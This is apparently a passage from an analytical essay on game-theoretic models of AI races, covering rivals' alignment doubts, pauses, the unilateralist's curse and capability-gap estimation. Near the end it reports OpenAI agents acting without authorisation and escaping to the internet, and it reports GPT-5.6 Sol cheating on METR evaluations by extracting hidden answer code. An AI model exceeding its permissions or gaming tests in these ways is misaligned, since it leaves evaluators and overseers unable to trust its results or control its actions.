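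A state may have to decide whether to attack without being sure of its rival's progress. *Peaceful Uncertainty* suggests that this doubt can make war less likely. In its model, states estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities, and older models that assume states know these shifts in advance predict too much war. This could apply to AI if governments revise their estimates as evidence arrives and don't treat every rumour of a breakthrough as true.

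States that are unsure of a rival's progress may plan for the worst case. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a sudden shift in power could make states quick to use force in a crisis, even if the fear were unjustified. AI Frontiers describes a possible spiral in which each government thinks the other might suspect a breakthrough and attack, so each has a reason to attack first. Better evidence about its own project could then help a state calm its rival, if the state could make that evidence believable.

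Governments are most likely to plan for the worst case when breakthroughs are sudden and they believe that coming second would be fatal. They can act cautiously if progress is slow enough to verify and a rival's lead would be temporary. Wildeford is sceptical of MAIM in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks and Khoja report that he and Oscar Delaney doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage, since the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a short lead into an overwhelming one. If Wildeford and Delaney are right, MAIM is less necessary, and an ambiguous signal is less likely to lead to war.

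Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if projects were heavily hardened against sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of open military attack, which would be dangerously unstable. A state would then have no limited response to an uncertain warning, and F would be much higher. The state might ignore more false alarms, but the consequences of each one it acted on would be far worse.

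Some researchers would rather reduce what a state stands to lose from waiting. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience and draws on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. In the false-alarm example, a state with F = 100 and M = 300 attacks a flagged project. If resilience lowered M to 200, the same state would need to be 33 per cent sure before attacking, but the flag would leave it only 32 per cent sure, so it would not attack.

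## How doubt about a rival's alignment changes incentives

The governments in the previous section feared that a rival's project would succeed. A competitor may also fear that a rival will finish first but be unable to control its system. That possibility makes losing worse, which is a reason to move faster, but it also makes the race as a whole less attractive, which is a reason to settle with the rival.

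### Losing to a system that may fail

Both effects follow from the payoff in the static race. Let P be a developer's chance of winning, and let q be the chance it gives to its rival's system being safe. The developer cannot see its rival's true safety level, so q takes that level's place, and the expected payoff is

sP + (1 − η)q(1 − P)

Emery-Xu and colleagues' condition for the best safety level in a race with luck still applies. With q in place of the rival's level and m for decisiveness, it becomes

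s = 1/(m(1 − P)) + (1 − η)q

The last term is the value of losing. When it falls, the developer gives up more safety to avoid losing.

With m = 5, η = 0.5 and P held at 0.5, a developer that puts the probability q that its rival's system is safe at 0.9 has a best safety level of 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.85, and racing is worth 0.65 to it. If q drops to 0.4, its best safety level falls to 0.60 and the value of racing falls to 0.40. If the two sides could settle on terms worth 0.5 to each, the developer would refuse at q = 0.9 and accept at q = 0.4. Doubt about the rival's system therefore makes the developer more willing to end the race, but also leads it to take more risk if the race continues.

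Doubt of this kind works like extra enmity. The developer acts as if the rival's system were certainly safe but enmity were 0.80 instead of 0.55. At full enmity (η = 1), the developer considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster, so racing is worth 0.20 whatever the value of q.

This is only an illustration, and holding P fixed simplifies it. A developer that cuts its safety normally improves its chance of winning. P stays at one half only if the rival cuts its safety equally, so the result above describes two equally capable developers that lose confidence in each other at the same time. If only one of them becomes doubtful, the results are milder:

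| Situation | Doubtful developer's safety level | Its chance of winning | Value of racing to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trust each other (q = 0.9) | 0.85 | 50% | 0.65 |
| Both doubt each other (q = 0.4) | 0.60 | 50% | 0.40 |
| One doubts; the rival keeps its pace | 0.74 | 63% | 0.54 |
| One doubts; the rival speeds up in response | 0.70 | 60% | 0.50 |

In the last row, the doubtful developer is close to indifferent between racing and a settlement worth 0.5. Its rival, which still trusts the developer's system, expects 0.58 from racing and would refuse the settlement. One-sided doubt therefore speeds up the race without producing this settlement.

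A developer that doubts its rival's alignment should also prefer an agreement under which neither side has to rely on the other's system. A joint project that used the rival's system would be worth less if the rival's reputation fell, whereas a joint halt would keep its value.

### When every system is in doubt

A developer that distrusts only its rival still has a better option, which is to win with its own system. Winning is worth less if the problem lies in methods that every developer uses.

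Suppose both developers start with q = 0.9 and then learn that current methods produce a controllable system only 60 per cent of the time, even with every precaution. This multiplies every safety level in the payoff by 0.6, so the value of racing drops from 0.65 to 0.39 and both developers would now accept a settlement worth 0.5. The gain from an extra win and the loss from cutting corners shrink by the same factor, so the best level of precaution stays at 0.85 and neither developer has a new reason to hurry.

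One system's failure should cast more doubt on others the more they have in common. Suppose a developer uses the standard training method and is 80 per cent confident that it is sound. A sound method produces a safe system 95 per cent of the time, and a flawed one 30 per cent of the time, so the developer gives its own system an 82 per cent chance of being safe. It then learns that a rival's system, trained in the same way, is unsafe. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the method is flawed rises from 20 to 78 per cent, and the developer's confidence in its own system falls to 44 per cent. If the rival had used an unrelated method, that confidence would have stayed at 82 per cent.

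Developers are tempted to attribute a rival's failure to carelessness, because they can then go on trusting themselves, and their doubt about the rival pushes them to race. If they attribute the failure to a method they also use, they have a reason to stop. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) takes a view closer to the second, arguing that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor.

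The development of the atomic bomb suggests that shared doubt about a technology's safety may not be enough to stop a race. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper on races for risky technologies, recall that in 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. A German bomb would have carried the same danger. Teller's calculations turned out to be flawed, but some worry remained until the first test in 1945, and the Americans went ahead partly because they feared that Germany was building a bomb. Given such strong enmity, they would have preferred to stop only if they had thought the disaster very likely.

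### When a state would choose to pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models how bad a shared disaster would have to be for self-interested states to stop developing superintelligence. Each of two states either pauses, which is safe, or races. If a racing state wins, the chance of disaster is 15 per cent, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. Both states lose C in a disaster, and a safe win is worth 1, so C = 10 means that a disaster is as bad as ten safe wins are good.

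Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (W = 1), and technological uncertainty σ is 0.1. If one state races while the other pauses, the racing state's chance of winning rises from 50 to 82 per cent. This is worth the risk as long as C is below about 1.6. Above that, each state prefers to pause if it is sure that the other will. Pausing while the rival keeps racing cuts a state's chance of winning to 18 per cent, so it is worthwhile only when C is above about 8.9.

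The paper describes four "worlds". In Preemption, where C is below 1.6, both states race. In Trust, where C is between 1.6 and 8.9, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable. In Safe Harmony, where C is above 8.9, both states pause. The fourth world, Subversion, requires a capability gap. If one state is ahead by 0.2 and C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because the leader's pause gives it a better chance of overtaking.

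In all these cases, the two states think a racing system equally dangerous whoever builds it. The thresholds change greatly if they don't. The following table keeps the speed advantage from racing the same and varies only the believed risk, again for two equally capable states:

| Risk that a state sees in its own racing system | Risk it sees in the rival's | Joint pause is stable if C is above | Pausing alone is worthwhile if C is above |
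|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| 15% | 30% | 1.6 | Never |

A state that learns all racing systems are twice as risky as it thought becomes more willing to pause, with or without its rival. But if it learns this only about its rival's system, it will not pause alone, however bad a disaster would be. Pausing alone would let the riskier rival win 82 per cent of the time, raising the overall chance of disaster from 22.5 to 24.5 per cent. A higher C, meaning a worse disaster, therefore strengthens the case for racing.

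The joint pause still holds in the last row because a rival that has stopped is no danger, however poor its safety work. But each state now needs the other to stop and no longer has any reason to stop first. A government could sincerely warn that superintelligence might kill everyone and still speed up its own programme if it thought the other side's superintelligence was the dangerous one.

Adding C to the model also changes the earlier result that doubt about the rival's system has no effect at W = 1, which now holds only if C is zero. If the payoffs are rescaled so that a disaster is worth 0 and a safe win is worth 1, enmity becomes W/(1 + C). Two bitter enemies with W = 1 that both regard a disaster as much worse than defeat therefore act like moderate rivals. At C = 1, their enmity is 0.5, the value in the first example.

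*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also conjectures that a moratorium would be stable in more cases if states were less sure of the capability gap. It does not test this, but a simple calculation with its formulas supports the idea. Suppose one of the two states is ahead by 0.2 and neither knows which. A joint pause is then stable if C is above 0.7. The threshold would be 1.6 if the states knew they were level, and 3.6 if both knew which one was ahead. This calculation assumes that neither state has any information about its own position. Earlier private-information results in the race literature suggest that a state that knew its programme was weak might be much harder to restrain.

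The paper argues that the perceived value of C is rising, and cites open letters, polls and government safety institutes. In polling by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition and employs two of the paper's contributors, 64 per cent of Americans thought superintelligence should wait until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. This evidence shows concern about AI in general, but not whether officials think their own country's systems are as dangerous as a rival's. In the table, whether concern leads to restraint depends on that difference.

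### Models in which both sides see the same danger

The model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), has a similar structure. Two countries choose at the same time between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks, and that country gets the larger reward. Acceleration makes the resulting system more dangerous.

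If being first is worth more than the perceived risks of acceleration, the countries tend to accelerate. If the risks outweigh the value of being first, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will favour speed until the countries have ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the global risks. But the countries in their model have identical information and beliefs from the start, so bad news about AI always applies to both sides' systems. The model therefore cannot represent a country that fears only its rival's systems.

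Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* makes a stronger case for restraint. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, they regard the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side would stop if it could rely on the other to do the same, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each prefers to race even if the other stops. Katzke and Futerman argue that racing increases the danger of both a great-power war and a loss of control, so mutual restraint is the only sound strategy.

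With equally capable states and the numbers above, one dilemma changes into the other at C = 1.6. Their argument is therefore strongest when both governments accept that the danger is large. The governments need not fully agree on the source of the danger, since a state that fears only its rival's system would still join a mutual pause. But such a state would race at the first sign that its rival had not stopped.

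### Racing to prevent someone else's disaster

In Stafford and colleagues' model, wanting to forestall a reckless rival can be enough to make a state deploy early. Two states learn about a technology over time. In each period, they see each other's level of knowledge and decide whether to deploy the technology and how powerful a version to use. A state that deploys the most powerful version it can build is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster. Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −e, where e measures enmity, and a disaster is worth −1 to both sides.

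Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival is about to deploy a system that has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster and will otherwise win. If a state counts a disaster as a loss of 1 and a rival's safe win as a loss of e, its expected loss from waiting is 0.3 + 0.7e. If it can end the race now with a system that has a 15 per cent chance of disaster, its expected loss from deploying is 0.15. It should deploy even if e is almost zero and it hardly minds who wins. If a disaster harmed only the state that caused it, the expected loss from waiting would be just 0.7e, and the state would wait whenever e was below about 0.21.

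Shared danger can make a cautious developer act early if it believes its own system is safer than its rival's. The rival may believe the same about its own system, in which case at least one of them is wrong.

A rival's position in the race partly indicates how worried others should be. Stafford and colleagues find that a laggard may be more dangerous than a level competitor, because it has to use technology it barely understands. In one computed case, a laggard that deploys its best available version runs an 11 per cent risk of disaster, but if it catches up, it can deploy something equally powerful with a 1 per cent risk. The overall danger is therefore greater when one competitor lags than when they are tied, but only if enmity is high and the laggard's weaker technology has a real chance of winning. A laggard without such a chance stays out of the race. It also waits if enmity is moderate,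 and the race then becomes riskier if it catches up.

This conflicts with Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which races are most dangerous when developers can see that they are nearly tied. The results differ because greater capability only makes developers faster in their model, while in the later model the knowledge that makes a system more powerful also makes a given level of power safer. Which model is closer to the truth for AI depends on whether laboratories learn to control their systems as they improve them.

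In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) show that firms may race even when they would rather nobody did. Each firm in the model divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of "doom" rises. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that does it.

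Suppose a safe win is worth 1, each firm's system has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and a disaster costs every firm 10. The winner's expected payoff is 0.8 − 2 = −1.2, so a firm with no competitors would not develop the technology. But if four rivals will race regardless, a firm that stays out still expects to lose 2. Joining gives it a one-in-five chance of winning, which reduces its expected loss to 1.84. All five would be better off under a rule that stopped everyone.

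According to the Harris School of Public Policy, this could explain why some leaders of AI companies warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while they invest billions in development. Such warnings don't prove bad faith, but the model doesn't establish that they are sincere either, because a firm that wanted to hamper its competitors could ask for the same rules.

The paper also suggests that a firm can slow its rivals by convincingly committing to a safer and slower approach. One reason, based on the formula at the start of this section, is that a rival fears losing less when it becomes more confident in the firm's system, so it sacrifices less of its own safety to win.

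### When more danger makes a race safer

If competitors respond to danger by becoming more careful, a more dangerous technology could end in fewer disasters. Stafford and colleagues find this in a computed case with fairly low enmity, which starts with one state ahead. The results depend on the risk of deploying the most powerful version available:

- Below about 17 per cent, both states deploy that version at every stage.
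- Between 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard does not deploy unless it catches up.
- Above 20 per cent, the leader also waits while it is ahead, and the states deploy a weaker and safer version if they draw level.

The overall chance of disaster rises within the first two ranges but drops when the risk passes 17 per cent and again when it passes 20 per cent. A safety improvement that cuts the risk from 21 to 16 per cent can therefore backfire by encouraging both states to deploy their most powerful versions. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. It is less of a problem when enmity is high, because states may already be taking the greatest risks they can.

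States act on the risk they perceive, so their errors matter too. If both thought the risk was 21 per cent when it was really 16, they would be more careful than necessary. If both thought it was 16 when it was really 21, they would deploy everything, and the chance of disaster would be higher than if they had correctly judged any risk in that range. Underestimating the risk is therefore the more harmful mistake here, though overestimating it would be worse for a technology whose benefits were urgent.

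Currie (2026) finds a similar pattern in a model of economic growth in *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, a draft bachelor's thesis. The chance of survival is lowest when AI is moderately dangerous, because competitors use a mildly dangerous technology heavily without much harm and leave a very dangerous one alone. Two models with a similar pattern are not strong evidence, particularly when one comes from an unfinished student paper, but they give reason to doubt that good news about AI safety always calms a race.

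Choi and colleagues find that firms with similar technologies are more likely to deploy too early. In their model, similar systems tend to be safe or unsafe together. A lead is most valuable if both products turn out to be safe, since an unsafe rival would have to withdraw. Similarity makes it more likely that both are safe. If each system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, both are safe 64 per cent of the time when the risks are independent and 80 per cent of the time when they are perfectly correlated.

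This result is compatible with the idea that shared doubt encourages restraint, because it concerns the similarity between the systems, not the chance that they are unsafe. As that chance increases in Choi and colleagues' model, the firms at first rush to deploy, then each hopes the other will test the market, and finally neither deploys early. Because the firms can withdraw an unsafe product after a first period of harm, the model is a better guide to faulty commercial releases than to irreversible disasters.

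### The most optimistic developer decides

Mistakes about safety are more likely to matter as the number of developers grows. When several developers can act alone, the result depends on the most optimistic one. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. It can affect even a group whose members are all careful and well-meaning, because one member's error is enough to trigger an action that the others rightly rejected.

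Suppose five developers each have an unsafe system, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging its system safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 41 per cent. With ten developers, that chance rises to 65 per cent. To cut the risk for five developers to 10 per cent, each would have to reduce its error rate to about 2 per cent.

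A careful laboratory faces a 34 per cent chance that at least one of the other four will go ahead by mistake, which supports the kind of doubt that favours speed. But the same arithmetic applies to the laboratory itself, so it should be less sure of its own judgement when others disagree.

Suppose all five developers assess the same method, which is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each judges correctly 90 per cent of the time. A developer that finds the method safe should be 90 per cent confident that it is. If it learns that another developer disagrees, its confidence should drop to 50 per cent, and if a second disagrees, to 10 per cent. If it ignored them both, it would deploy a probably unsafe method with 90 per cent confidence that it was safe.

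Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in such a position lean towards conforming with the group. An agreement could make this a rule. If at least three of the five developers had to approve a system before anyone deployed it, the chance of approving an unsafe one would fall below 1 per cent. The rule would also delay deployment and sometimes block a safe system that one developer had understood better than the rest.

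These figures all assume that the developers make mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same faulty test, there would be a 10 per cent chance that all five were wrong and a 90 per cent chance that none was. The chance of at least one error would be lower than in the independent case, but a vote would no longer catch the error.

### What the 2026 incidents suggest about self-knowledge

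Events in 2026 suggest that developers do not always know what their own systems will do. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI reviewed its models' activity after the July incident involving Hugging Face, and has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents. In September, one of its research models gained limited internet access.

These incidents suggest that a developer may not know how safe its own system is, since OpenAI needed a review to learn how much its agents had done without permission. They are only weak evidence that OpenAI's systems would cause a catastrophe if deployed.

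The incidents don't show how often developers misjudge their systems, so they cannot confirm the 10 per cent in the example above. They also come from a single company, so they cannot show whether different developers tend to make the same mistakes. But in the earlier example of a shared training method, finding one unsafe rival system lowered a developer's confidence in its own from 82 to 44 per cent. Although real incidents are less clear-cut, another laboratory that used similar training and tests would be unwise to conclude that only OpenAI had a problem. It might have a clean record only because it had looked less carefully or disclosed less.

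*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives an economic reason for such errors to persist. The cost of having AI do a task falls quickly, but checking the result takes scarce human time, so each firm can profit from deploying unverified work while others bear much of the risk. Using AI to check AI is cheaper, but Catalini, Hui and Wu warn that it creates false confidence if both systems have the same blind spots. If several developers did this with similar models, they could all miss the same errors, and each might take the others' approval as confirmation.

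### Agreements that reduce the doubt

A halt protects each side from the other's system without making either system safer. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a deal that could provide some protection and also make systems somewhat safer. A laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. The draft is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power under a treaty that requires most of them to give up nuclear weapons.

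Payments would be less reliable than shared knowledge. If the leader paid the laggard in instalments, the leader would stop paying once the laggard could no longer catch up, and the laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. If the leader paid everything at once, the laggard could take the money and race anyway. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to re-enter the race if the leader breaks its promise, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep it.

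Such a deal does not always exist. When a small advance brings little benefit, the leader can persuade a laggard to stay out only if the laggard is far enough behind. When small advances are valuable and the final prize is large, the laggard must instead be close enough to threaten a serious race. Stafford and Trager find that the deal can work even when the two sides cannot monitor each other perfectly.

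The laggard also receives technology that the leader has already tested, so it need not repeat the leader's mistakes. This raises q in the first formula, and a leader that trusts the laggard's systems more has less reason to cut its own safety. But shared technology also makes the two sides' systems more alike, so a flaw the leader missed would affect both. And if the shared knowledge made the laggard's most powerful system only slightly safer, risk compensation could lead the laggard to deploy a system it would otherwise have held back.

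## How precisely a rival's capability can be estimated

A developer worries most about a rival's unsafe system when that rival may finish first. To judge how likely that is, the developer needs an estimate of the capability gap between them. In the static models, players know this gap exactly or not at all. Real estimates have a margin of error, and the true gap sometimes falls outside it.

### Combining a new report with earlier beliefs

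Suppose a government thinks its rival is about 6 months behind but is far from sure. Its belief follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 6 months and a standard deviation, or typical error, of 4 months. It therefore sees roughly a two-thirds chance that the rival is between 2 and 10 months behind, and a 6.7 per cent chance that the rival is ahead.

Intelligence analysts then report a lag of 2 months, with a standard deviation of e. Bayes' rule weights each figure by one over its squared error, so the government's new belief is another normal distribution, with

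best estimate = (6/4² + 2/e²) / (1/4² + 1/e²)

standard deviation = 1 / √(1/4² + 1/e²)

If e is 4, the report and the earlier belief count equally, so the best estimate is halfway between them. If e is 1, the report counts 16 times as much as the earlier belief.

| | Best estimate of the lag | Standard deviation | Chance that the rival is ahead | Chance that the lag is under 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
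| Before the report | 6.0 months | 4.0 | 6.7% | 23% |
| After a report with an error of 4 months | 4.0 months | 2.8 | 7.9% | 36% |
| After a report with an error of 1 month | 2.2 months | 1.0 | 1.1% | 78% |

The more accurate report shows that the race is closer but that the rival is almost certainly not ahead. This should reassure a government that fears only being overtaken, but it gives a government that would cut safety whenever its rival came within 3 months a strong reason to do so.

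The report in this example is bad news, but across all the reports the government might receive, its revised estimate still averages 6 months. More accurate reports leave that average unchanged and spread the possible estimates more widely. The chance that the government's best estimate falls below 3 months is 14 per cent if reports have an error of 4 months and 22 per cent if the error is 1 month. The chance of a best estimate above 9 months rises by the same amount. More accurate intelligence therefore makes the government more likely to estimate a near-tie and more likely to estimate a wide gap, which have opposite effects on safety.

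### How a margin of error changes the race

A small extension of Armstrong and colleagues' model covers a capability gap that both developers know only roughly. It assumes that enmity is 1 and that the better performer always wins. Both developers see the same estimate of the gap, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation τ, and neither knows anything more. The gap and τ are in the model's units of capability, not in months.

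If the estimate puts the two level, the calculation for the no-information condition applies with one change. The chance that a small safety cut ε turns a loss into a win is now about 0.4ε/τ instead of ε/μ, so both developers choose

s = 1.25τ

A vaguer estimate makes level rivals more careful, because neither can count on a small cut to change the winner. The same method gives these risks of disaster when one developer seems to be ahead:

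| Estimated gap | No error | Error of 0.1 | Error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 87% | 37% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 68% | 32% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 16% | 14% |

An error of 0.5 removes most of the danger of a visible tie but adds some danger when the gap is wide, because the laggard can hope that the estimate is wrong. At a gap of 0.4, a slight error is worse than none, since the leader gives up a little safety in case its rival is closer than it looks. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, luck similarly makes near-ties safer and wide gaps riskier.

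This calculation ignores that a developer usually knows its own capability better than its rival does. It still suggests that rough public estimates may be less dangerous than exact ones when competitors are nearly equal in capability.

### Planning for the pessimistic end

A government may have good reason to plan for a shorter lag than its best estimate. Suppose that overestimating the lag by a month causes nine times as much loss as underestimating it by a month, because the government cannot make up for a late response. It would then minimise its expected loss by planning for a lag that has only a 10 per cent chance of being longer than the true one.

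In the first example, that planning figure is 0.9 months before the report. A report with an error of 4 months lowers it to 0.4 months, while one with an error of 1 month raises it to 1.0 months. Although the more accurate report shortens the best estimate by almost 4 months, it leaves this government slightly less worried than before.

Officials may also lean towards pessimism because a missed breakthrough damages a career more than an unnecessary crash programme does. If two evenly matched rivals each plan as if the other were ahead, both will race harder than the facts warrant. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a result of this kind, in which a player that overestimates its rival invests too much in capability and raises the risk of disaster. They also cite models of pre-war bargaining in which greater uncertainty about an opponent makes fighting more likely.

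### Reports that lean one way

The updating formula assumes that reports are as likely to be too high as too low. A rival that controls what analysts see can make this assumption false, and it may have reasons to. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe work by Kydd in which states that others regard as weak tend to arm secretly to get better terms. In a model by Meirowitz and Sartori, states hide their capabilities for the same purpose, even when this makes war more likely.

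Suppose the rival is 2 months behind but has held back its last 3 months of work, so analysts report a lag of 5 months. A government that assumes the report's error is 1 month would estimate the lag at 5.1 months and see almost no chance that the rival is ahead. Ten more reports based on the same visible systems would make the government more confident in its estimate without correcting the error.

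If the government suspects concealment, it can correct for it. Suppose it expects about 3 months of hidden work, with a standard deviation of 2 months. It then treats the report as showing a lag of 2 months, with an error of 2.2 months. Its best estimate of the lag becomes 3.0 months, which is closer to the truth than the uncorrected estimate. The probability it assigns to the rival being ahead becomes 6.5 per cent, almost the same as before the report, so the report is no longer reassuring.

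### The missile gap

Bluffing leads countries to overestimate a rival's capability, as it did in the missile race of the late 1950s, when the United States was in fact far ahead. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union when it shot one down in May 1960, which ended the flights over its territory.

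The US National Intelligence Estimate of June 1961 estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 intercontinental missile launchers. Air Force intelligence thought the number was higher, while Army and Navy intelligence thought it was only a few. Analysts had seen few launchers and relied heavily on what they believed the Soviet Union could build and would want. By September, satellite photographs had led them to cut the estimate to 10 to 25.

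The United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four, so the United States led by ten to one. The middle of the June range would have put it behind by almost two to one, and even the September range did not include the true Soviet number.

The June range was too high because analysts shared mistaken assumptions about Soviet plans. Satellites helped because they supplied evidence that Khrushchev's boasts could not affect. The Army and Navy view shows that an estimate outside the official range may be right, though policymakers could not have known at the time which service to believe.

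### Measuring models in human working time

Satellites can't measure AI capability, so observers compare models' test results. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models' lag behind US models has varied between four and 14 months since 2023. That range is not a margin of error for the current lag, and each model's score has its own error.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains a widely quoted measure and how METR calculates it:

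1. Skilled people attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on expert guesses or on times from quality checks.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time for the task.
4. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses one half.

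A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI works on it. The human times are for people new to the project, who would take longer than its regular staff.

The measure is least precise for the best models, because few tasks are hard enough to test them. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take humans eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. This temporarily narrowed the confidence intervals. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the set has few very long tasks and that the times humans need for them are often only guesses. METR calls any figure above 16 hours unreliable.

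OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exposed another problem. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
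|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| METR discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that, under the usual rule, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR did not regard any of the three figures as robust. It used other scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

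That was a sensible use of the updating rule, which gives most weight to earlier beliefs when new evidence is weak. But a government that estimated a rival's progress this way would tend to miss a sudden jump, which is what it fears most.

### From hours to months

Converting these errors into months of progress allows a comparison with the gap between rivals. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon of the best models doubled every four months on METR's original plot. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings, or about 15 months. Sol's interval under the usual rule spans 12 months, and counting its cheating as success rather than failure moves the estimate by at least 18 months. All of these exceed the seven months by which Chinese models trail on average.

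A comparison between two models can be more reliable than either model's score, because some errors affect both scores. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, which widened the confidence intervals by 14 per cent. A systematic error in these human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to almost five months of progress. But an error that moved both models' horizons by the same factor would not change the lag between them. Doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could still distort the lag, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data.

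Equal ratios between time horizons do not always mean equal gaps in capability, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A laggard moving through the 2-to-30-minute range would seem to catch up quickly and then stall.

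How precisely a rival's capability can be estimated also depends on the type of task. In the full title of its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR also warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, the update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

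Estimates of capability are also lower when they are based on real work inside a laboratory. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents succeeded at 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March 2026. Their 50 per cent horizon on this work was therefore probably no more than about three hours in October, although METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours on its own tasks months earlier. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in practice. The difference may partly reflect how each organisation estimates human time. A rival therefore cannot assume that a lead on tests means an equal lead in automating research.

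Outsiders also have less evidence about some competitors than others. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists past evaluations, with developer involvement for every American model and none of the Chinese ones. The latest listed report on Chinese models dates from June 2025. METR added a horizon for China's Kimi K2 Thinking that November, but its log of later updates, which runs to May 2026, contains only American models. METR warns against treating its results as a complete record of the most capable systems.

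Given these margins of error, real competitors fall somewhere between the private and public conditions, because they know only roughly how capable a rival's released models are.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

A confidence interval covers only the model that someone tested. Because laboratories release their models late, the gap between released models can differ from the gap between the laboratories. If both sides advance with a constant lag between them, then

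true lag = visible lag + leader's release delay − laggard's release delay

If the visible lag is 7 months, the true lag is 10 months when the leader holds its models back for 4 months and the laggard for 1, but only 4 months when the leader's delay is 1 month and the laggard's is 4. A leader knows its own delay but has to guess its rival's.

Unreleased models can also hide a change of pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on non-public data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the assessment covered three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha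 puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives an earlier estimate of 1.7, which excluded the newest internal models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi observes that anyone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had barely changed apart from one jump.

A competitor that last saw a new Anthropic model four months ago and assumes the old pace would allow for four months of hidden progress. At 1.9 times that pace, it should allow for 7.6 months' worth of progress at the old pace, with a confidence interval of 6 to 11 months.

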